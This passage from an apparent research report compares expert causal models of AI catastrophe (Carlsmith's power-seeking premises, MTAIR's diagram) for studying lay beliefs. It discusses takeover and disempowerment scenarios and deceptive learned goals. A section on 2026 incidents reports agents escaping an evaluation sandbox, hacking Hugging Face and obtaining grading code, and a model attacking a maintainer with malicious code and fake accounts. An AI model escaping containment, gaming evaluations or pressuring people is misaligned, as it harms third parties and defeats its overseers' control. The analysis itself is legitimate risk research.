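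Experts contributing to a diagram need the option of answering "I don't know" about any arrow, and the researcher must keep those answers separate from "there is no such influence". Leaving out an arrow is a strong claim that no influence exists, and a specialist in image recognition who skips a question about international crises hasn't made that claim. The researcher should also record who declined to take part and why, since the results would otherwise omit refusals like Dietterich's.

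### Three ways to combine the experts

One option is to merge all the experts' views into a single model. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. On average, they judged that without further precautions, dangerous AI capabilities had a 21.5 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, and competition between developers or states had a 16.6 per cent chance. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, which is far short of an existential catastrophe.

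The method can remove disagreements that come from misread definitions, but an average can still hide disagreements about causes. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may have had different causal pathways in mind for the same risk. Two experts who both estimate a risk at 20 per cent might draw causal diagrams that share no links.

Another option is to draw a separate model for each school of thought. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) offers a precedent. It surveyed four groups with different outlooks, including participants in a philosophy conference, who were often critical of claims about easy progress, and people committed to building AGI. The "tool" and "agent" views that Field contrasts could serve as two such schools, but they are clusters of correlated statements, and individual experts don't divide so neatly. Of the experts, 43 per cent agreed with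 the "tool" statement that risks are overstated, and 77 per cent agreed with the "agent" statement that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Neither model would represent these experts properly.

The remaining option is a single model that includes every arrow a substantial group of experts accepts and marks the disputed ones. The researcher needs to decide in advance what counts as disputed. For example, the researcher could mark an arrow if more than a fifth of the experts in any group reject it, not counting those who answered "I don't know".

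The choice of design affects what an analyst can say about a lay person. Suppose one person says "if it went wrong, they'd just unplug it", which about a third of Field's respondents believed, and another says "it will wake up and hate us, like in the films". One of Field's respondents called an idea similar to the second remark the main misconception about catastrophic risk, and we assume here that none of the panel's experts holds it.

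| Design | "They'd just unplug it" | "It will wake up and hate us" |
|---|---|---|
| One merged model | An error, if most experts think shutdown could fail | An error |
| Parallel models | Matches the "tool" model and conflicts with the "agent" model | Matches neither |
| One model with disputed arrows marked | Takes a side on a disputed arrow | An error |

A merged model makes counting easy, but lay people who agree with a minority of experts are counted as mistaken. Parallel models avoid this, but they require coding every interview several times, and the result is mostly a count of how many people resemble each school. Marking disputed arrows lets an analyst report separately how often lay people miss something nearly all experts accept, how often they take a side in a real dispute, and how often they believe something no expert does. A message writer needs to treat these cases differently,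 because correcting someone on a disputed point would mean presenting one school's opinion as fact.

Marking disputed arrows can't capture every disagreement. Researchers who reject the catastrophe framing may object to the outcome at the end of the diagram, or to giving it any attention, and a written note beside the diagram can record that objection. The single model with disputed arrows is still the best of the three designs for comparing lay beliefs about causes, because it preserves the disagreement without requiring the analyst to decide who is right.

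### Why language models can't replace the panel

Recruiting such a panel takes months, while a language model can draft a diagram in seconds. Asking many models probably would not supply the missing variety, however. Kauk put Grace's general question about extinction or disempowerment to 241 models from 33 developers, and their answers averaged 10.2 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, compared with 0 to 70 per cent for 1,321 AI researchers. Most of the models also gave rogue AI as the most likely cause.

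Agreement among experts is good evidence when they reach the same answer from different information or by different methods. But language models learn from much the same text, which includes published surveys on this question. In 18 per cent of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Developers also train their models to answer in particular ways, and Kauk concludes that the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by that training.

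A standard formula shows how little a large number of models helps when they share their errors. If the errors of any two of *n* equally reliable judges have correlation *r*, averaging the judges' answers is as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the correlation between models were 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, 241 models would be equivalent to 241/121, or about two, independent judges. Adding another thousand models would barely change that number.

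Kauk found patterns that simple copying doesn't obviously explain. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0 per cent for models at the lowest prices to 13.2 per cent for those at the highest. Perhaps the more expensive models' estimates reflect information about their own abilities. These models may also have absorbed more of the writing on AI risk. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist in models trained without the published figures.

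Language models are safer as assistants to a human panel. Field used one to extract the main objections to AI safety from transcripts of 42 interviews with AI researchers, then based his nine statements on the most common ones. O'Donovan and colleagues tried older topic-sorting software on their survey answers, found it unhelpful and coded 3,718 of them by hand. In both cases the data came from people, so anyone who doubts a category can check it against what they said. A list of causes that a model generates itself has no such record, so the only way to check it is to ask the experts.

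## Carlsmith's six-premise argument as a candidate

Carlsmith gives each of his six premises a probability, so a reader who doubts the conclusion can point to which premises they question.

### The six premises and their probabilities

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have three properties:

- Advanced capabilities: the system outperforms the best people at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
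- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of how the world works.
- Strategic awareness: the model is good enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. The system could work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or resisted shutdown.

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the board. A language model that merely writes out a business plan on request isn't planning in this sense, since it doesn't choose its words to bring about some result.

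The table gives the premises in plain words, all with a deadline of 2070.

| Premise | Content | Estimate if all earlier premises hold | Chance that this and all earlier premises hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
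| Harmful power-seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives Carlsmith's original estimate of about 5 per cent. He later raised it to over 10 per cent without giving new figures for the premises. He never claimed much precision. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood.

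The estimates can be multiplied only because each is conditional on all the premises before it. The 40 per cent for disempowerment applies to a world in which power-seeking AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. The overall chance of such disempowerment as of 2021 is 5.4 per cent on these figures, which already includes the doubts about feasibility, incentives, alignment and harmful power-seeking. Using 5.4 per cent in place of 40 per cent would count those doubts twice and reduce the final answer from 5.1 to 0.7 per cent.

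The mistake matters because the premises aren't independent. If safe systems are hard to build and companies badly want to deploy AI systems, a serious failure becomes more likely, and Carlsmith took this into account when he estimated the probability of harmful power-seeking.

### The reasoning behind each premise

Carlsmith based his figure for feasibility on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on his colleagues' research and on expert opinion. He argues that people have incentives to build systems that plan, mainly because such systems are useful. Running a factory or a series of experiments means working towards a goal as circumstances change, so a system that can't plan can do only part of the job. Planning might also emerge from training whether or not anyone wants it. He counts this as an incentive too, just as manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables if those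 are the cheapest to make. His main reason for doubt is that collections of specialised tools might do the same work without forming a system that plans.

Alignment is difficult partly because developers usually train a system on a stand-in for what they want. One team rewarded an AI for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, and it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Even if developers measure success perfectly, the system may learn a different objective from the one they intended. If every training maze has a green arrow at the exit, a system may learn to look for green arrows, and it will go the wrong way when someone moves the arrow.

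Carlsmith still put this premise at only 40 per cent. He thought it would be very hard to build a system that would avoid seeking power in every physically possible situation, but developers only need it to do so in the situations it actually encounters. They can narrow its skills, monitor it or give it short-term objectives, which leave it little time to benefit from extra power.

A faulty objective need not lead to power-seeking. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electricity grid and, during certain storms, supplies only one town when it should supply two. This is harmful, but engineers can fix it. The system becomes far more dangerous if it hacks into other computers to improve its calculations, or stops the engineers from taking back control. Instrumental convergence is the reason to expect such behaviour, since money, computing power and continued operation help with almost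 any objective. In an OpenAI experiment, AI players in a game of hide-and-seek learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place, although they were rewarded only for hiding or finding.

Not everyone seeks power, but Carlsmith thinks this is largely because of the effort it takes. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. An AI system that could gain power with little effort would be in a position like that of the person crossing the street.

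Carlsmith accepts that nobody will sell cleaning robots that kill the customer's cat. He worries that developers will deploy dangerous systems that are very useful and behave well in testing, perhaps in order to be deployed. As more developers become able to build APS systems, the least careful will take risks that put pressure on the rest. However, companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid a mistake that does a trillion dollars of damage, and they would probably get warning from smaller failures first.

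A trillion dollars in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and far less serious than the loss of human control. Carlsmith thought people might well contain the problem at that point, as countries cut back on nuclear power after a few accidents. But decades of warnings about climate change have not solved that problem. His argument does not require a sudden leap in AI abilities. It also does not require a single system to take over the world, because many systems could push people aside between them. He leaves a 5 per cent chance that losing control would not be a catastrophe, to allow for AI systems that make something good of the future without us.

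### Whether misaligned systems would seek that much power

The step from faulty objectives to a bid for power has attracted detailed criticism from philosophers. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Such agents are likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity.

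Thorstad argues that the conclusion needs the last claim, which doesn't follow from the others. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. It also isn't enough to show that an AI system has a flaw in its goals, since a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless.

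Many known cases of goals going wrong involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to hoard keys instead of opening chests. Thorstad expects systems with a broad knowledge of human affairs to do better. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

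Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. A leading proof, published by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, works by counting. In a much simplified version, an agent can be switched off, or it can stay on and end up in room A or room B. There are six ways to assign the values 3, 2 and 1 to these three outcomes. Being switched off has the highest value in two of them, so the agent does better by staying on in the other four. With nine rooms, staying on would be better in nine-tenths of the possible assignments.

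Thorstad replies that the same method proves too much. Suppose designers add a "Dreamland" that the agent can never leave, with a great many states, in all of which it harmlessly counts sheep. The counting method implies that most agents would choose to go there, so the danger would be easy to remove. If a clever agent would instead see that Dreamland is much like being switched off, then the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do. Training also doesn't assign values at random. There are many ways to harm an old lady who wants to cross the road and only one way to help her, but a decent person doesn't help her by chance. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that such proofs assume an AI system intelligent enough to overpower humanity but unable to understand why it shouldn't.

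Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the idea. He models an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events and whose values for the final outcomes are random, so no outcome is favored from the start. Power tends to be useful in this model, but it is often impossible to tell which of two options brings more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a fortune might serve some goals better than a seat in government would, and other goals worse. The prediction that an agent will pursue power is firmer if the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, since it could then bring about almost any outcome. Tarsney leaves open how hard it will be to train this tendency out.

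The objections weaken the proofs more than Carlsmith's argument, which doesn't assume random goals. He describes instrumental convergence as an empirical claim and accepts that training might teach systems never to consider seizing power. He can also answer the GPT-4o exchange, because he holds that a system can understand what people want without being motivated to do it.

Thorstad's last claim is also stronger than the chain requires. It concerns a wide range of intelligent agents, but a few deployed systems might be enough, and many systems that each want limited power could together disempower humanity. Thorstad also restates the premises without their conditions. In Carlsmith's original, the estimate for harmful power-seeking already assumes that dangerous systems are much easier to build than safe ones. Restoring that condition moves most of Thorstad's objection to the premise about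 alignment difficulty rather than defeating it, because anyone who expects ordinary training to produce decent values will give that premise a low probability.

Both sides can accept that power is useful to an AI system and still disagree about whether training will stop it from taking too much. An expert reference model should therefore mark the arrow from "power is useful" to "the system takes too much power" as disputed.

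### Conditions for disaster or for survival

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Eli Lifland both gave much higher probabilities than Carlsmith, and both object to the form of his argument. Carlsmith lists what must go wrong for a disaster, and they would rather list what must go right for survival. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's six conditions, which must all hold, with a later argument by Soares in which any one of several conditions could cause a catastrophe.

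The choice of list can change the answer a great deal. Suppose survival requires that researchers learn to align advanced systems in time, that the leading developers all use the method, and that nobody builds a dangerous system later. Chances of 50, 75 and 60 per cent for these steps sound moderate, but their product leaves only a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. (Multiplying many stages can also bias people's estimates, which is a separate problem.)

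In principle the two lists should agree, because the probabilities of disaster and survival add up to one. But each list leaves out some possible futures, and multiplying the numbers implicitly assigns those futures to the opposite outcome. Any catastrophe the author didn't think of counts as survival if the list gives conditions for disaster, and any way of surviving that the author didn't think of counts as disaster if it gives conditions for survival.

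Lifland compares the problem to a board game, in which good players look for positions that make a win likely. The equivalent for AI would be a stable state in which no one is going to deploy a system that disempowers humanity. He thinks Carlsmith's wording leads readers to picture one system or group of systems going wrong, and so overlook how many developers there will be. That number affects the total risk. For example, if each of 20 developers independently had a 5 per cent chance of deploying a disastrous system, the chance that at least one did so would be 64 per cent.

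Carlsmith replied to Soares that people might survive without meeting all the proposed conditions for survival. Alignment could be easy enough for a mediocre research community to manage, or AI could arrive before anyone had prepared for it and still do no lasting harm. A list of requirements leaves out this kind of unplanned success unless someone shows that each item is necessary. Carlsmith told Lifland that aiming at a good final state would bring in too many other problems, such as people misusing AI systems that work as intended. Lifland answered that the state only has to be stable enough to prevent catastrophe.

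The better form depends on how the danger works. A list of conditions for disaster suits a harm that requires a particular sequence of events and that people can stop at any point, as a householder can with radon. If the danger keeps coming back and allows no second try, such as a stored virus that could kill everyone if it escaped even once, a list of conditions for survival is better. AI is more like the virus if there are many developers and failures are hard to reverse, and Carlsmith and his critics disagree on those two points.

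Lay people will state both conditions for catastrophe and conditions for survival. "We'll be fine as long as governments regulate it" is a condition for survival, and an analyst with only Carlsmith's premises would have to restate it as a condition for catastrophe before coding it. With a node for whether governments regulate AI, and arrows from it to whatever regulation affects, the analyst could code the remark as it stands.

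### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 has changed

Feasibility, as Carlsmith defined it, is now largely settled. AI agents complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the best systems do things in parts of mathematics and computer security that leading specialists had failed to do. Thorstad still lists feasibility among the premises one could attack, but he means systems powerful enough to disempower humanity, which is a much higher bar. Carlsmith deliberately made his definition broad enough to include systems that might not be very threatening, so meeting it is weaker evidence of danger than it may seem.

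The premise about incentives is largely settled too, since companies now compete to sell systems that plan.

If both premises are certain and the other estimates stay the same, the chain gives 9.9 per cent, nearly twice the original figure. However, the early arrival of capable agents should change the other estimates too. In 2021 Carlsmith noted that researchers might have 50 years to make progress on alignment, and the early arrival has removed much of that time. It also leaves more years before 2070 in which something could go wrong. But systems that only just meet the definition are easier to contain than the ones many readers had in mind.

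There is partial evidence for alignment difficulty and harmful power-seeking, most of it from two incidents in July 2026. In the first, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluation group, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 took part in the attack. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on its research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and obtained private grading code.

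The agents escaped from a contained environment, hacked, and coordinated illicitly with other AI systems, all of which are on Carlsmith's 2021 list of possible power-seeking behaviors. He also foresaw "unintentional deployment", in which a system gains influence in the outside world before anyone has released it. Yet METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. This narrow aim is closer to that of the boat that circled the green blocks than to a plan to control people. The incident is good evidence that faulty objectives can lead capable agents to take access they were never given, but much weaker evidence that they would go on to seek lasting power.

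The other incident happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. It had given the model internet access and turned off its safeguards against cyberattacks, so the test is a poor guide to how often such incidents would happen in ordinary use.

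The institute later replayed the scenario, and the results bear on Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't make it attack less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. A model's answer to a moral question is therefore weak evidence of what it will do in the middle of a task. This supports Carlsmith's distinction between understanding and motivation, though the harm here is much smaller than disempowering humanity.

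Neither incident shows how hard the problem is to fix, which is the subject of the premise about alignment difficulty. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Training may have improved their objectives, or they may have become better at recognising tests. Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that more capable systems would give fewer warning signs, whether or not they were safer, because they could better predict which misbehaviour people would detect.

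No incident has caused damage close to a trillion dollars. The evidence on disempowerment is no better than it was in 2021, since nobody has yet had to contain power-seeking on that scale. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", Carlsmith's term for early failures that people can still correct. Whether the industry corrects its course will be some evidence on the disempowerment premise. No incident could settle the catastrophe premise, because it is mostly a judgement about which futures are worth having.

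### How the chain does on the seven tests

Carlsmith's chain of premises is short, and doubters can use most of it without changing it. Thorstad rejects the conclusion, but he only removed the conditions and added labels before showing where he disagreed. Most of the people who object to the structure are more worried than Carlsmith. Checking only whether sceptics accept the model would miss their objection, so the panel should include both groups.

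Carlsmith's argument works less well as a causal chain. Strong incentives cause companies to build APS systems, but the premise about alignment difficulty is a comparison between two engineering tasks, and the catastrophe premise is a judgment about an outcome that has already happened. Anyone who redraws the chain as an influence diagram will have to replace these two premises with events or quantities that can affect one another.

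The premises also contain little that a voter or an employee could change, though the rest of Carlsmith's report contains much more. It includes a chart of what influences a decision to deploy, with profit, prestige and fear of competitors on one side and regulation, legal costs and concern for public safety on the other. These influences would make better nodes for a public model than the premise they support, and interviewees are more likely to mention them.

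The premises need plainer names, and nobody appears to have checked whether two coders would sort lay remarks into them the same way. For example, "They'll release it before it's safe because of the money" could go under incentives, alignment difficulty or harmful power-seeking. However, Carlsmith dated his estimates, revised the total and said he would be reassured by a finding that planning systems are not especially useful.

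The chain clearly fails the test of covering the main routes to catastrophe, because it contains only misaligned power-seeking. It leaves out malicious use, the most common main worry in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, and the gradual handover of decisions to systems that never sought power. The chain could supply the misalignment branch of a larger diagram if its steps were rewritten as causes, but the other branches have to come from elsewhere.

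## The Modeling Transformative AI Risks diagram as a candidate

The MTAIR diagram covers more than Carlsmith's chain. It includes several ways of losing control slowly as well as a takeover, and it already consists of nodes and arrows. But it was built to find out where disagreements about AI risk come from, and many of its arrows show what supports a belief rather than what causes an event.

### Earlier diagrams

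Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, combined a fault tree with an influence diagram. They considered one kind of catastrophe, in which an AI improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. It then gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power for one actor or coalition to overcome all opposition, and uses it to do great harm. Six conditions must all hold:

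- it is possible for AI to reach such intelligence by improving itself
- people build an AI that can start the process
- containment fails
- people try and fail to make the AI's goals safe, or don't try
- the AI doesn't make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it from acting on them

The influence diagram adds decisions that could prevent some of these conditions, such as setting up boards to review risky research. Barrett and Baum draw a separate arrow from the review boards to each way of building the first self-improving AI. A board might have more power over a large dedicated project than over an AI that emerges from the internet.

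Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, and they couldn't settle one part of the structure. Developers might take several precautions before an AI starts to improve itself, such as giving it safe goals and making sure those goals stay the same. Nobody knows whether one precaution would be enough or whether all are necessary, so they labelled the connection "AND/OR?". Suppose there are four precautions, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of failing. The chance of disaster at this point is about 6 per cent if one successful precaution is enough, but about 94 per cent if all four must succeed.

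*Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) maps hypotheses that alignment researchers dispute. Each arrow shows that one hypothesis, research approach or scenario favours or disfavours another. A reader asked why an arrow ran from goal-directed AI to people being economically outcompeted, and suggested a different target for it. The reply, written some months after the map, gave only a reconstruction of the reason and explained that the suggested connection was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget".

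That is a sensible way to keep a map readable, but in an influence diagram a missing arrow means there is no direct influence. Another reader ran into this problem when he rebuilt the map in belief-network software and found no arrow from having many good AI tools to people's ability to correct course, although better tools would obviously help. A third reader pointed out that the map covered only accidents, not misuse or structural risk.

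### How the MTAIR modules fit together

The MTAIR team, led by Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander, set out to expand Cottier and Shah's map and turn it into a model that could calculate probabilities. The team published its diagram in a series of posts from 2021. They used software that lets a node open into a smaller diagram, called a module. Most of the modules concern high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing work that people do.

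The diagram starts with analogies that people draw from human evolution, human culture, the brain, the history of AI and current machine learning. The team uses them to estimate, among other things, how hard it is to make a system more intelligent once it is near the human level. For example, some people take the fact that human DNA holds only about 750 megabytes of information as a sign that the brain has a simple design and that further improvements will be easy.

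The team combines such claims with a simple form of Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of claim 1 × strength of claim 2 × …

The strength of a claim is how many times more likely the claim is to be true if improvements are easy than if they are hard. Suppose someone starts with even odds that improvements are easy. She accepts that the brain's cortex has much the same structure throughout, and gives this a strength of 2. She also accepts that AI methods relying on sheer computing power have tended to outperform others, and gives this 1.5. Her odds become 1 × 2 × 1.5, or 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. With this method, two people can agree that a claim is true and still disagree about how much it matters. However, the method treats the claims as separate pieces of evidence, so it exaggerates their combined strength when two of them reflect the same fact about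 the brain.

The next part of the diagram estimates when HLMI will arrive and by what method. A project's computing power equals its budget divided by the price of computing. A race between governments makes a large state project more likely, and the team assumes that such a project would spend about 1 per cent of the richest country's GDP. The team then models several methods, including current deep learning, simulated evolution and copying a human brain, and uses the date of the first success as the arrival date.

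*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* covers what happens around and after that date. It summarises the views of the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson and an unnamed sceptic. An intelligence explosion here means AI speeding up AI research so much that progress becomes extremely fast.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
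| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sudden jump in ability around HLMI | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth after HLMI | Ever faster, with no significant slower stage | Ever faster, after doublings that take about a year | Doubles every few weeks or months | Takes years or longer to double |
| Many comparably powerful systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four can use the same nodes and disagree only about the answers. An expert reference model needs this if doubters are to accept its structure, and MTAIR does well here. But the team filled in the table from its own understanding of published views, and the sceptic isn't a particular person. A real sceptic might object that a single scale of intelligence makes no sense. The team partly anticipated this objection by including a node for whether general intelligence is a coherent concept.

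*Modeling Risks from Learned Optimization* covers another module, on goals that AI systems acquire in training. Training might produce a system that pursues an objective of its own and behaves well only so that people will deploy it. Safety researchers might align HLMI before it arrives, or build systems that accept correction so that people can fix faults as they appear. Misaligned HLMI therefore occurs only if HLMI arrives, nobody has aligned it in advance and people can't correct it in time. Correction is harder if the system is deceptive or if AI is improving quickly.

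A misaligned system also needs enough power to take over. The leading project might gain a decisive strategic advantage before its rivals have HLMI, or it might overtake them later. Several systems might form a coalition. In each case, governments, laws and other AI systems must fail to stop the takeover. The team is very uncertain how large a lead this would take. It uses more than half of the world's economic output as an upper limit, but notes that Hitler took over Germany mostly through political manipulation, without anything like that share of Germany's wealth.

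A takeover requires both the means and a person or AI system that chooses to do it. An AI system might seek influence because influence helps with most goals, or the people in charge might direct an obedient system to take power for them.

### The four outcomes and their limits

The team thought a catastrophe could unfold in too many ways to model in detail. The diagram therefore ends at points of no return, after which an existential catastrophe is very likely.

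| Outcome | What happens | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophically misaligned HLMI | One project or coalition overcomes all opposition and causes an existential catastrophe | A decisive strategic advantage, and aims in conflict with humanity's |
| Slow-rolling catastrophe | Many AI systems pursue imperfect stand-ins for what people want and send civilisation irreversibly off course | Misaligned HLMI, a society dependent on AI, and stand-ins that differ dangerously from what people want |
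| Correlated automation failure | Many AI systems seek influence and collectively take power from people | Misaligned HLMI, a society dependent on AI, and influence-seeking |
| Extreme Moloch | AI helps people get what they want, but competition between them destroys most of what they value | Extreme competition, with no need for misaligned HLMI or dependence on AI |

The last three also require that nobody gains a decisive strategic advantage. The name "Moloch" comes from an essay about destructive competition.

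The diagram includes only part of what people may mean by malicious use. It represents misuse through the intentions of the people running the leading project. Even if the project's AI does exactly what they want, the project counts as misaligned if their aims would lead to an existential catastrophe. This would cover a dictator who used obedient AI to take over the world, but not a terrorist who used AI to design a pathogen, because the terrorist could kill a great many people without being able to overcome all opposition.

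The team acknowledges several limits in its model of the slower outcomes. It considers the logic more binary than is justified. For example, a country might depend on AI to run its power stations but not its army, and a single yes-or-no node for dependence can't represent this. The model also leaves out recovery from a temporary loss of control, and worlds in which some HLMI systems are aligned and others aren't. The team adds that researchers agree very little on how to distinguish the types of failure.

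These gaps would matter in interviews. One person might say that good AIs will stop the bad ones, and another that people will take back control after a bad scare. An analyst could code the first remark in the module on decisive strategic advantage, where other AI systems can help stop the leading project, but would have nowhere to code either remark under the slower outcomes.

The diagram also includes little detail about politics. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* acknowledges that regulation and slow political processes might delay growth considerably or cause periods of stagnation. Laypeople would probably mention these sources of delay first.

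### How far the project got

The team planned to ask experts for a probability at each node, then have a computer draw values at random many times and count how often each outcome occurred. It first wanted to know whether experts understood the terms the same way. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* describes a method from anthropology called pile sorting. Each expert receives cards with terms from the field, sorts them into groups and explains the arrangement to an interviewer. The expert can add cards or put the same term in several groups.

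At that point the team had tried the method only internally, and hadn't worked out how to summarise the results except through long discussion. Englander told a reader that the project had not done much of the quantitative work or formal elicitation. In June 2022 the team published a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, which describes the software as an initial version that can incorporate probability estimates. The report says the model is based on an extensive literature review and engagement with experts. This engagement included comments on the posts, which the team had invited partly for that purpose.

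The diagram therefore represents the team's understanding of the literature, revised after comments from other researchers. It doesn't show which arrows a panel of experts from different fields would accept. Pile sorting may be more useful than the diagram for a study of the public, since lay people could sort the same cards if the terms were in plain language.

The work also influenced later modelling. The *Preface* to a thesis on AMTAIR, a successor project, calls the original approach pioneering but "arduously manual". A later interactive model uses Carlsmith's numbers.

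### Causes and reasons

*Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, the page that introduces the posts, describes an attempt to map the hypotheses and points of disagreement in debates about catastrophic risk. The team states that it did not build a causal model. An arrow means that learning about one node should change the probability of another. Some arrows are also causal, but the diagram doesn't mark which.

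The table follows one path from a root node (one with no arrows into it) to catastrophe. It applies the first of the seven tests, whether arrows mean causation, to each step.

| From | To | Is the arrow causal? |
|---|---|---|
| The small human genome suggests a simple brain | Improvements in intelligence are easy near the human level | No, it is evidence |
| Improvements are easy | HLMI needs few further breakthroughs | Yes, though nobody can change how hard the problem is |
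| Few breakthroughs remain | Ability jumps suddenly when researchers make the last one | Yes |
| Ability jumps suddenly | One project is far ahead | Yes |
| One project is far ahead | It gains a decisive strategic advantage | Yes, if nothing stops it |
| The project has this advantage and its aims conflict with humanity's | Existential catastrophe | Yes |

Like the test reading in the radon example, the size of the human genome is evidence, not a cause, because a larger genome wouldn't make AI any harder to improve. The same is true of all the analogies at the start of the diagram, so a large part of the diagram shows the arguments in a debate.

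Suppose an interviewee says, "One company will crack it overnight, and then nobody will be able to stop them." She has described most of the causal part of this path. But an analyst using the whole MTAIR diagram would count her silence on genomes, human evolution and the history of AI as gaps in her knowledge. A writer who tried to fill those gaps would explain DNA to people who wanted to know about AI companies. Another interviewee might say, "We evolved from apes, so machines will overtake us too." His statement would match a node in the expert model, even though it doesn't mention any cause of a catastrophe.

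Elsewhere in the diagram, an arrow runs from effect to cause. It goes from the date when HLMI arrives to the number of breakthroughs still needed, because an early date would suggest that few remain. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* says it is fine if this feels "backwards". That direction works for calculating probabilities, as with the fuel tank and its gauge. But if an interviewee said, "They still need some big discoveries, so it won't happen for decades," an analyst comparing this with the diagram would mark the link as reversed, even though the interviewee has cause and effect the right way round. The diagram can't contain both arrows because it has to be acyclic.

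This arrow would also mislead anyone who used it to judge a policy. A law delaying HLMI by ten years would leave the scientific problem as hard as before, but the arrow, read causally, implies that the law would increase the number of breakthroughs needed and so make a sudden jump less likely. If chips kept improving during the delay, a jump might even be larger, because a new method could use the spare computing power at once.

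None of this is a fault in a map of disagreements. A researcher studying which arguments persuade the public could compare interviews directly with the analogies, but would need a separate diagram to study what people think causes a catastrophe.

### Parts worth keeping

Much of the later part of the diagram is causal and could go into an expert reference model with some repairs.

| Module | What to do with it |
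|---|---|
| Analogies and prior beliefs | Leave out of the causal diagram, and keep as a list of reasons people give |
| Paths to HLMI | Keep the arrows from a race to budgets, computing power and the arrival date, and drop the weighting of forecasting methods |
| Takeoff speed | Keep the arrows from a sudden jump to one project's lead, and reverse the arrow between arrival date and breakthroughs |
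| Learned goals and safety research | Keep, with plainer names |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Keep almost whole |
| Influence-seeking | Keep the behaviour and its causes in the system's design, and drop the general arguments for expecting it |
| Outcomes | Keep all four, and add recovery, worlds with both aligned and misaligned systems, and misuse by people who can't take over |

The influence-seeking module needs the most care because it mixes causes of influence-seeking with arguments for expecting it. A system's deceptive goals could cause it to seek influence. Analogies with companies and states are only arguments for expecting this, as is the claim that a large fraction of possible agents would seek influence. That claim resembles the counting arguments that Thorstad criticises.

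The names throughout the diagram will need rewording. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* reports that specialists dispute what a "mesa-optimiser" is, so the term would be useless in an interview. "The AI learns a goal its makers didn't intend" is less exact but easier to ask about. Some of the content is also out of date. The budget calculation starts from the most expensive AI project as of 2021, and the team's example of cutting-edge deep learning is GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

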